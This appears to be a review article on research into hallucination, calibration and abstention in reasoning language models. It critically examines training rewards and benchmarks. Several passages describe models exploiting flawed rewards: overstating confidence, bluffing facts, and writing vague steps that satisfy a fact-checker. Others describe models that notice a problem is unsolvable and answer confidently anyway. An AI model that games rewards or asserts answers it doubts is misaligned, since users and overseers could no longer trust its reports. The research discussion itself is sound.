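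Only four of the ten responses followed the required form. Some of the others left out the fallacy check or the final verdict. Sathish interprets this as a sign that the model learned the content of the reasoning but not its structure. A simpler explanation is that the base model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, could solve most of these puzzles anyway. The model evidently did not need the complete form for the six correct answers that lacked it. In the reported ablations, changing the formatting instructions or the randomness of sampling strongly affected performance, but neither change tests whether Nyaya works better than another way of laying out an argument.

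The final phase is the most relevant to hallucination because it gives the model an approved way to express uncertainty. But logic puzzles give the model little practice at this, since each one contains everything needed to reach a definite answer. Five of the 55 examples are also deliberately flawed, including one that claims certainty without grounds. Sathish labels these five for possible use in later contrastive training, but includes them in the ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every example.

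### Rewarding steady reasoning and justified confidence

A reward can also concern the model's uncertainty rather than the layout of its argument. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, using 100 competition mathematics problems for training and 100 for testing. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The reward has three terms:

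- **Confidence.** The model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and earns 2*c* − 1 if its answer is right, or loses the same amount if it is wrong.
- **Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The model loses points if its most uncertain moment in the chain of thought is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.
- **Format.** The model gains a point for laying out its reasoning, answer and confidence correctly, and loses one otherwise.

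The confidence term rewards a model for exaggerating how likely its answer is to be right or wrong, so it does not reward calibration in the strict sense. If the model has probability *q* of being right and states confidence *c*, its expected reward is (2*q* − 1)(2*c* − 1). This is highest at *c* = 1 for any *q* above one half, and at *c* = 0 for any *q* below it. A model with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.16 on average by stating 0.7, and 0.40 by claiming certainty. The term does still teach a model to distinguish answers that are probably right from answers that are probably wrong.

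Accuracy rose from 34% to 37%. This gain is not statistically significant, although Zou and colleagues say it is. Even if three problems changed from wrong to right and none changed back, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. Better formatting might explain the gain, since the scoring program had to extract answers from the responses, and the share of responses with a valid format rose from 52% to 96% after training.

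The model's confidence estimates improved more. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.22 to 0.11. A model that always stated 37% confidence would score 0.23, so the trained model must have learned something about which of its answers were right. The expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy among answers of similar confidence, fell from 0.42 to 0.19. The 0.42 may be wrong, because the paper gives the original model's average gap between confidence and result as 0.38, and the expected calibration error for the same answers cannot be larger than that.

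In the ablation, the confidence reward alone reduced the calibration error to 0.24, and the entropy reward alone reduced it to 0.31. Accuracy differed by only two points between the three versions, too little to distinguish them on 100 problems. Both rewards use the model's uncertainty, and neither requires valid logic or checks facts. The confidence reward also depends on whether the answer is right, so it is partly an outcome reward, and the experiment had no control rewarded only for correct answers. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about honesty than about reasoning, and none about factual questions.

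### Rewarding facts in the chain of thought

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reward models for true statements in their reasoning. Their paper, *KnowRL*, argues that rewarding only the final answer makes hallucination worse, because models can reach right answers through invented facts. They assembled 3,177 factual questions with matching Wikipedia text. During training, GPT-4o-mini splits the chain of thought into claims, and another model checks whether the Wikipedia text supports each one.

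In the June 2025 version of the method, a properly formatted response earns:

- 3 points if the answer is right;
- min(*s*/15, 1) points if the answer is wrong, where *s* is the number of supported claims in the reasoning.

The reward encourages a model to recite relevant facts but does little to discourage bluffing. The factual term applies only when the answer is wrong, so a right answer earns 3 points even if the model invented every step. (Bad formatting lowers any response's reward by 2 points.) The factual term also counts supported claims without subtracting unsupported ones, so fifteen true claims earn full marks no matter how many false ones accompany them. And if the grader marks "I don't know" as incorrect, abstaining earns no more than a confident wrong answer with the same reasoning.

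Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. One had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, had been trained with reinforcement learning. As a "cold start", they first briefly fine-tuned both models on 1,798 of DeepSeek-R1's correct answers to other factual questions.

| Score before and after KnowRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview |
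|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 33.1 → 38.2 | 34.4 → 37.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9% → 4.6% | 5.2% → 4.6% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 11.2% → 13.9% | 13.3% → 16.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3% → 37.4% | 31.3% → 34.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% → 13.3% | 6.7% → 10.0% |

The factual scores mostly rose, and reasoning suffered little, since the AIME changes amount to one problem out of thirty in each direction. But the models remained extremely unreliable. Ren and colleagues compute SimpleQA accuracy only over the questions a model tried to answer, so after training both models still got more than 95% of their attempts wrong. The TruthfulQA score measures how closely a response's wording matches reference answers, so a model can improve its score without becoming more truthful.

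Much of the improvement was possible without a factual reward. After ordinary fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses, without reinforcement learning, the distilled model scored 37.1 on TruthfulQA, 4.1% on SimpleQA and 12.7% on Chinese SimpleQA. The same fine-tuning gave Skywork higher scores than KnowRL did on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA.

The reward ablation gives better evidence that facts matter. After the cold start, the distilled model scored 3.7% on SimpleQA when trained on the format reward alone, 4.0% with the format and correctness rewards, 6.2% with the format and factual rewards, and only 4.6% with all three. Without the cold start, adding the factual reward to the format reward lowered the score from 2.4% to 1.6%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model first has to learn what a factual chain of thought looks like. They also found that the rewards can conflict. Without a cold start,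 adding the factual reward to the other two cut the AIME score from 20% to 6.7%, or from six problems to two.

One of their comparisons bears directly on the reasoning claim, although it involves no training. When they asked the distilled model to criticise and revise its own answers, its score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 34% to 45% on GPQA, but only from 1.9% to 2.6% on SimpleQA. The same procedure raised Skywork's AIME score from 6.7% to 36.7% and lowered its SimpleQA score from 5.2% to 2.9%. Reasoning improved greatly while factual accuracy barely changed or got worse, as one would expect if most SimpleQA errors are knowledge errors.

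### When a model supplies the facts

Jiao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Trustworthy Reasoning*, replaced the encyclopedia with a trained fact-checker in a method called RELIANCE. To train the checker, they had DeepSeek-R1 turn Wikipedia entries into about 6,000 questions with step-by-step answers. They made false versions by swapping names, dates and places for others of the same type. In one example, a biography of the Victorian poet Adelaide Anne Procter begins with the name of the actor Gene Wilder. The best checker classified 97% of 1,000 test examples correctly, but giving every example the same label would have achieved 87%.

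The main term of the reward is the share of reasoning steps that the checker accepts. Other terms reward a final answer close in meaning to the reference answer, the right format, and a suitable length. Jiao and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and measured the share of factually correct steps.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | 42.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled, with added mathematics training | 73.6% | 87.5% |
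| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.4% | 80.2% |

Performance on reasoning tests hardly changed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 82.4% to 83.2% on a mathematics test, from 33.8% to 34.2% on GPQA and from 16.1% to 17.5% on a programming test.

The ablation clearly shows that the improvement depended on rewarding factual steps. Without the factual term, the smallest model scored 43.5%, almost the same as before training, even though it still earned rewards for format, length and a good final answer. Without the answer-similarity term, it scored 82.9%. Training failed completely with the factual term alone, and also without the format or length term, so some structure was necessary too.

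The same checker provides the training reward and grades the test, so training makes a model better at producing whatever the checker accepts, which may not be the same as stating facts. The checker sees only the question and the step, with no reference text, and it was trained on examples whose errors were swapped names, dates and places. A model might score well by writing vague steps with few names. Other models' scores support this suspicion. The same evaluation gives OpenAI's o1 82.6% and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 76.9%, and a model with half a billion parameters could not believably become more knowledgeable than either by training on a few thousand questions. A convincing test would have human readers or an independent fact-checker grade the same steps.

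These results may also not carry over to larger models. The largest of the four models gained the least, at 9 points, and the model that gained 50 points had started far below the rest. None of the models trained in these five studies exceeds 8 billion parameters. Models of that size store few obscure facts for a factual reward to draw out, and they make many reasoning errors that a larger model would avoid. A larger model might therefore benefit more from the factual reward and less from training in logic, but this is a guess until someone runs the same ablations on a larger model.

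Jiao and colleagues describe a case that suggests the factual reward may have taught their model caution. They asked it whether morphine could treat vomiting in a one-year-old. Before training, it reasoned its way to a dose, which could have been fatal. After training, it wrote that it was not certain, considered possible causes of the vomiting, and recommended seeing a doctor. That response requires no new medical knowledge or better logic. An admission of ignorance contains no false names or dates for a checker to reject, so a reward for factual steps may also reward caution. If that happened more widely, some of the improvement credited to reasoning is an improvement in honesty. To find out, researchers would need to count how often the model abstains before and after training, and on which questions.

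## Comparisons in which reasoning training increases hallucination

Published results on whether reasoning models hallucinate more seem to contradict each other. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, note that DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA scores for its reasoning model R1 after post-training, while OpenAI reported more hallucination from o3 than from the earlier o1. The results disagree partly because researchers make three different comparisons and describe each as the effect of "reasoning".

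| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its reasoning-trained sibling | The weights, and usually the amount of thinking before each answer | The pretraining |
| One model with thinking on and off | Whether the model writes a chain of thought | The weights |
| One model at several reasoning budgets | How long the chain of thought can be | The weights |

Only a comparison between sibling models, one with reasoning training and one without, can show what that training does. Switching thinking off in a reasoning model doesn't undo its training, so that test measures only the effect of the chain of thought. Some researchers also compare a group of reasoning models with a group of unrelated models, which doesn't control for other differences between them.

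The studies also measure different things. Some count correct answers to answerable questions, and others count abstentions on unanswerable ones. A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

### Factual accuracy after three training recipes

Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, using SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. They grouped the models by whether developers had fine-tuned them on long written-out reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, or had used only one of these two stages.

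| Recipe | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. The results fit this pattern consistently, but the groups differ in more than the recipe. Large developers use the full recipe for their flagship models, whereas the models trained with reinforcement learning alone are mostly research projects. Some of the pairs are also not closely matched. One pair compares Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Another compares GLM-4-Z1-9B with a different chat model, because its developer had not released the base model. The closest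 match in the full-recipe group is GLM-4-Z1-32B and its base model, where accuracy rose by 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the training data or the length of training.

They describe two failure patterns in the chains of thought. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording one mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. When they asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, repeated an invented line of dialogue and never reached an answer. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer departs from the reasoning. One fine-tuned model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band, the Red Hot Peppers, and then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll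 Morton's.)

Both patterns were more common in DeepMath-Zero than in GLM-4-Z1-32B. Flaw repetition appeared in 15–18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and about 6% of the GLM model's, while mismatches appeared in 4–5% and about 1%. A fine-tuned Qwen model showed flaw repetition in 10–18% of its wrong answers but had few mismatches. The two patterns can't account for all of the lost accuracy. On TriviaQA, DeepMath-Zero's accuracy fell by 20 points, but the patterns affect at most 19% of its wrong answers, or about 12% of all questions.

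The endless loops also make accuracy a weak measure of hallucination, because a response that never reaches an answer lowers accuracy without being a confident falsehood. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, so each lost correct answer could have been replaced by a false answer, an abstention or a loop. The largest drop, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, may therefore considerably overstate the increase in hallucination.

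Yao and colleagues' calibration results are more informative. They asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but it rose for two fine-tuned models and for DeepMath-Zero, where it went from 0.114 to 0.156. DeepMath-Zero's consistency therefore became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Yao and colleagues also report that probes recover less information about uncertainty from the activations of models trained with one stage. But four of the five rows in the table for this result exactly repeat the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to disregard the result.

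Another possible explanation is that retraining overwrites facts. If so, models whose weights changed more should lose more accuracy. But the weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B moved almost 300 times as far on average as those of DeepMath-Zero, and of the two, only GLM-4-Z1-32B improved. The amount of change is therefore a poor predictor of lost accuracy, though this doesn't rule out forgetting, since a small change to the wrong weights could do harm.

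### Abstention before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain from questions they can't answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing problems.

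The main score is recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions where it should have. The researchers counted any response that avoided a direct answer as an abstention, including one that asked for the missing detail or gave a partial answer with caveats. A small Llama model classified the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

One comparison used two pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained for reasoning. The pairs were Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics, where both had extra training. They often invented information that the questions left out. The training had its intended effect on answerable problems, since s1.1 solved more of them than Qwen did.

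The developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, so reinforcement learning does not explain the 24%. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, provides a more direct test of reinforcement learning's effect. Its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved in most categories during the first two stages and got worse after the last. The result was similar for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Successive copies of a model differ by only one stage, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning of this type reduces abstention.

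The exception was the category of questions that lacked necessary context, such as the one about the dog. Tülu's abstention on these questions fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any training that rewarded correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few questions of this type.

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The models in AbstentionBench could still abstain. When a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) described when to do so, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary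 abstention. So at least part of the problem concerns honesty more than reasoning.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did their own training, so they could control conditions that researchers using released models had to accept. They applied reinforcement learning to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

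After ordinary training, all four models abstained less on three sets of unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues call this the hallucination tax and report that it can cut abstention by more than 80%. This reduction is relative, and the starting rates were low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the flawed word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

They then repeated the training with some problems replaced by unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by deleting a key condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers are possible. The model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while the model trained on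 some unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

Each cell in the table below shows the result after ordinary reinforcement learning, followed by the result when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable.

| Model | Abstention on flawed word problems | Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
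| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The change is very large for three of the models. These models learned to solve problems and to abstain in the same training run, so reinforcement learning for mathematics does not have to destroy abstention. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were flawed, but its average abstention rate on unanswerable questions reached about 90% when 30% were flawed.

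Accuracy fell more on harder problems, by 3 to 10 points on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition. The reward helps explain why. A model earned 1 point for solving an intact problem, 1 point for saying "I don't know" to a flawed one, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *u* to the problem being flawed and probability *q* to its own answer being right, abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns *q*. With a tenth of the problems flawed, a model that couldn't distinguish flawed problems from intact ones would do best to abstain whenever its answer had less than a 10% chance of being right, and with half of them flawed, it would do best to abstain on everything. Real models can partly distinguish them, but they still lost more right answers as the share of flawed problems rose. With half the problems flawed, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 45%, compared with 55% after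 ordinary training.

This reward trains a model to recognise defective questions, which is narrower than admitting ignorance. If an intact problem was too hard for the model, answering "I don't know" earned nothing, just like a wrong answer. Some of the supposedly flawed problems were not flawed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 87% to be correct.

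Because the training contained only mathematics, Song and colleagues interpret the factual results as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they tested abstention only on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model that said "I don't know" to everything except mathematics would score 100% on that test. Including ordinary factual questions, such as the capital of France, would have shown whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99% because it recognised unanswerable questions or because it refused all factual ones.

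### The same model with thinking on and off

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three kinds of small worlds. A computer program tracks the complete state of each world, so it can check a model's claims automatically. In the first kind, a character explores a grid of rooms with fires, floods and doors that open when something heavy rests on a plate. The other two are chess positions and the logs of software tasks in a computer terminal. Most of the information a model needs is in the prompt, so these tests mainly measure reasoning errors and provide little evidence about how often a model invents facts such as birthdays.

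On the grid, thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. In the terminal tasks it helped both.

| Error rate by thinking budget | Off | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | not reported |
| Grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Terminal, GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
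| Terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 13.8% |

Thinking helped even more in chess, where GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3% to 0.3% and Sonnet's from 39.7% to 19.8%. These gains may be inflated because models with thinking off had little room to work through a position in their answers. They could write at most 256 tokens (chunks of text), compared with about 16,000 for thinking.

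Sonnet gets worse on the grid mostly on questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood will have covered after a given number of steps. Its error rate on these rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the highest budget. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting future states gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps, and they cite a similar finding for models that interpret images. But chess questions about the result of a hypothetical move also require prediction, and thinking cut GPT-5.5's error rate on those from 43% to 1%, though Sonnet's fell only from 49% to 44%. Whether prediction goes wrong seems to depend on the model and on how familiar the rules are.

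They also suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention, because in the terminal tasks GPT-5.5 did worse on questions with no determinable answer at three of its four thinking levels than with thinking off. This evidence is weak because the drop from 80.8% to 76.9% at medium budget amounts to about four questions, GPT-5.5 did better at the high setting than with thinking off, and Sonnet improved at every level.

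The experiments in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* test something closer to factual hallucination. For each of 2,925 questions, the researchers chose two scientists with similar careers, wrote a biography that broadly fits both, and added one fact that rules out one of them. The model saw only the two names and the description, so it had to recall the deciding fact. The researchers tested DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning and non-reasoning modes, and the other models at low and high thinking levels.

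| Error rate | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.2% |

(Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.)

The researchers also asked each model about the two deciding facts in separate questions, to distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from failures to use what the model knew. At low thinking, Claude got both facts right for 76% of the original questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. At high thinking, that share fell to under 3%. Errors made despite knowing both facts fell from about 424 to 66, and all other errors fell from about 275 to 116.

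Thinking helped most when Claude already had the facts, as we would expect from the distinction between reasoning errors and knowledge errors. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight model settings.

The paper attributes such errors to associations that are common in the training text and override the deciding fact. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so fame alone doesn't explain the errors. In a second test, on everyday choices such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%, but the test did not vary the amount of thinking. Both tests force a choice between two options, so they can't show whether thinking makes a model more likely to abstain.

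### Longer thinking and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's chain of thought at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it respond. With a longer chain of thought, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained on unanswerable ones no more often on one dataset and less often on another. The distilled DeepSeek model behaved similarly, while the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

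In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) found the opposite with another model. They recombined parts of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 fake ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and kept only those that never appear in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which the model did not abstain.

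OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less with more reasoning. When asked what invented terms mean, it had a hallucination rate of 55% at the low reasoning level and 41% at the medium level. For questions about where a term originated or was discovered, the rate fell from 73% to 44%. These figures include only responses that reached a final answer, and at higher levels the model often ran out of space first. If the unfinished responses would mostly have been hallucinations, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

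At both levels, GPT-OSS-20B rarely claimed that an invented term existed when asked directly whether it did. The rate was 4% at the low level, compared with 55% when the question was what the term meant. The model could apparently identify most of the terms as doubtful, but it often answered as if they existed when the question assumed they did.

Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. Their data support this less well, because they don't compare any reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart. When asked for the meaning of invented terms, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B hallucinated 67% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%, but Gemma 3 12B, which they don't class as a reasoning model, reached 87%. Differences between model families are evidently large enough to hide an effect of reasoning training or be mistaken for one.

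### Rewards, length or training data

The best-supported explanation for why models abstained less after training is that the outcome reward gave them nothing for abstaining, so guessing could only help. Tülu 3 abstained less after its reinforcement learning stage, as did all four models that Song and colleagues trained. When abstaining could earn a reward, three of those four abstained on most unanswerable questions.

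Rewarding correct answers does not explain all of these results. Tülu began abstaining less often on questions with missing context before reinforcement learning, and the two models behind the 24% figure were trained by imitation. Those two may have copied the habit of always answering from training examples that nearly all end in a definite answer, but then the immediate cause is the data. The reward also does not explain why some models in the comparison by Yao and colleagues answered fewer trivia questions correctly, since it favors correct answers. Loops, mismatches and other damage from training are more likely causes.

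Longer answers could also increase hallucination by containing more claims. That may matter for essays and reports, but it can't explain most of the results here, because the questions called for a short answer, a choice between two names or an abstention. Even a response that correctly abstains can include false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that had correctly declined to describe an invented concept, and 11 contained false information about something related. Lengthening the chain of thought, rather than the answer, has no consistent effect on abstention. With more thinking, s1.1 got worse at abstaining and GPT-OSS-20B got better.

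The effect of training data is harder to separate from the effect of reward. Song and colleagues held the model, the algorithm and the source of the problems fixed, which makes theirs the best-controlled experiment of the group. But replacing a tenth of the problems both showed the models flawed questions and gave them their only opportunity to earn a reward by abstaining. Two further training runs could separate these effects. One would include the flawed problems but give no reward for "I don't know". The other would use only intact problems and give a small reward for abstaining on those that the model can't solve.

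## Training models to question false or incomplete questions

James runs three sprints, three times a week. How many metres does he run in a week? A model that fabricates might assume 100-metre sprints and answer 900. A sound reply would say that he runs nine sprints and ask how long each one is. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) uses a version of this problem to test whether models detect the missing information.

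Critical thinking is usually hard to score, but it is easier when researchers remove necessary information from a question, because they know exactly what is missing. A good reply requires the reasoning to notice the gap and the honesty to point it out instead of answering. Models often notice the gap but answer anyway.

### Noticing a gap without acting on it

Fan and colleagues built four sets of unanswerable problems. One contains 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). Another contains 300 simple word problems, each ending with a question from a different problem, so a story about cookies might be followed by a question about pencils. For the other two, they deleted a necessary condition from 582 grade-school problems and 58 competition problems. GPT-4o judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

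On the incomplete grade-school problems, five models without reasoning training abstained 44–55% of the time, compared with 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The closest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. s1.1 abstained less often, on 16% of the grade-school problems instead of 44%, and on 57% of the mismatched ones instead of 98%. But OpenAI's o1 had the highest abstention rate on the grade-school problems, 56%, so a reasoning model can do well on this test.

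Most reasoning models also wrote far more when a problem was incomplete. R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete grade-school problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones, while GPT-4o used about 200 on both. When asked only for the value of *a*, R1 generated reasoning for several minutes, then answered 2.

R1 had usually noticed the missing information. In 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete grade-school problems, it expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by the second step of its reasoning. It hedged much less on complete problems, using "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 4 times per response, compared with about 45 times per response to an incomplete problem.

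Fan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does too little to limit the length of reasoning, and that other models then learn to reason at length by imitation. They tested only the second claim. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to the formula problems, the model wrote longer responses to grade-school problems and abstained less often on the incomplete ones.

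### Contradictory premises

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested 15 models on questions that contain an error. In one, 10% of a library's 50 books are in German, and a later sentence says 20%. The test has four types of error:

- a premise that contradicts another premise;
- a false inference from several premises;
- a partial solution with a mistake, which the model has to continue;
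- a faulty solution followed by a new question on the same topic.

They wrote 1,200 problems, 100 for each of the four types at each of three levels of difficulty. Each problem has a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check for errors.

| Share of flawed problems in which the model pointed out the error | Without instruction | With instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
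| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason better are not consistently better at criticising premises. Thinking raised the unprompted rate of all three Qwen3 models they tested by 6 to 11 points, but R1's rate was 21 points below V3's. The Qwen3 comparison changes only whether the model thinks, whereas R1 and V3 also differ in post-training. Thinking may therefore help a model find errors, while some kinds of reasoning training may discourage it from reporting them. When told to look for errors, R1 found them about as often as V3 (last column), which supports this explanation.

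No sound problem included the instruction, so the last column doesn't show how often these models would have falsely reported errors. The unprompted rates may also make the models look worse than they were, because the new question in the fourth type of problem doesn't concern the mistake, and a model could answer correctly without mentioning the mistake.

These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current products, but the pattern also appears in some newer open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Relative to the ordinary versions, the reasoning versions were much worse at abstaining than at answering.

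### Rewarding a request for the missing fact

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, train a model to ask for what is missing and then use it, a method they call GRIL. They removed one sentence containing a number from each of a set of mathematics problems, checked automatically that the problem had become unsolvable, and mixed in an equal number of complete problems. Training takes the form of a conversation of up to four turns:

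1. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, it earns nothing and a program gives it negative feedback.
2. If it replies that the information is insufficient, the program supplies the missing sentence. The model earns a detection reward, which halves with each turn it has already used.
3. If it then solves the problem, it earns a solving reward.

Detection has a weight of 0.3 and solving 0.7. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns the usual reward and an unnecessary request incurs a 2-point penalty.

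Suppose that the detection, solving and usual rewards are each worth 1 point before weighting. A model that immediately asks for the missing information and then solves the problem earns 1 point, while one that invents an answer before asking earns 0.85. Inventing an answer first loses the model only 0.15 points, while a needless request loses it 2. If the model's chance of eventually solving the problem is the same either way, asking first earns more on average only when the model is more than 93% sure that something is missing. These rewards discourage false alarms, but they rely on a second chance that real users often can't give, because they may not realise that the first answer was invented.

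The table shows the share of incomplete grade-school problems in which each model noticed the gap, followed by the share it eventually solved.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt warning of gaps | Supervised fine-tuning | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% / 2% | 46% / 21% | 65% / 32% | 91% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% / 21% | 82% / 55% | 90% / 63% | 88% / 74% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24% / 16% | 79% / 45% | 82% / 48% | 85% / 52% |
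| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% / 41% | 89% / 67% | 93% / 64% | 97% / 73% |

The most striking gain, from 5% to 91%, came from a model that was unusually bad to begin with. For the other three, a warning in the prompt produced most of the improvement, and training with GRIL raised the detection rate only 5 to 8 points above that. GRIL had a larger advantage over the warning in solving the problems, partly because the models became better at mathematics. On complete grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 77% to 84% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 52% to 70%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a problem is complete teaches a model to reason more carefully. But half of the training rewarded correct answers to complete problems, which alone could explain the gain.

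### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. One unanswerable problem in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the equation cos(arctan *x*) = *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*. A useful reply would point out that *y* is undefined. Asking for the value of *x* would not help, because the equation already determines it.

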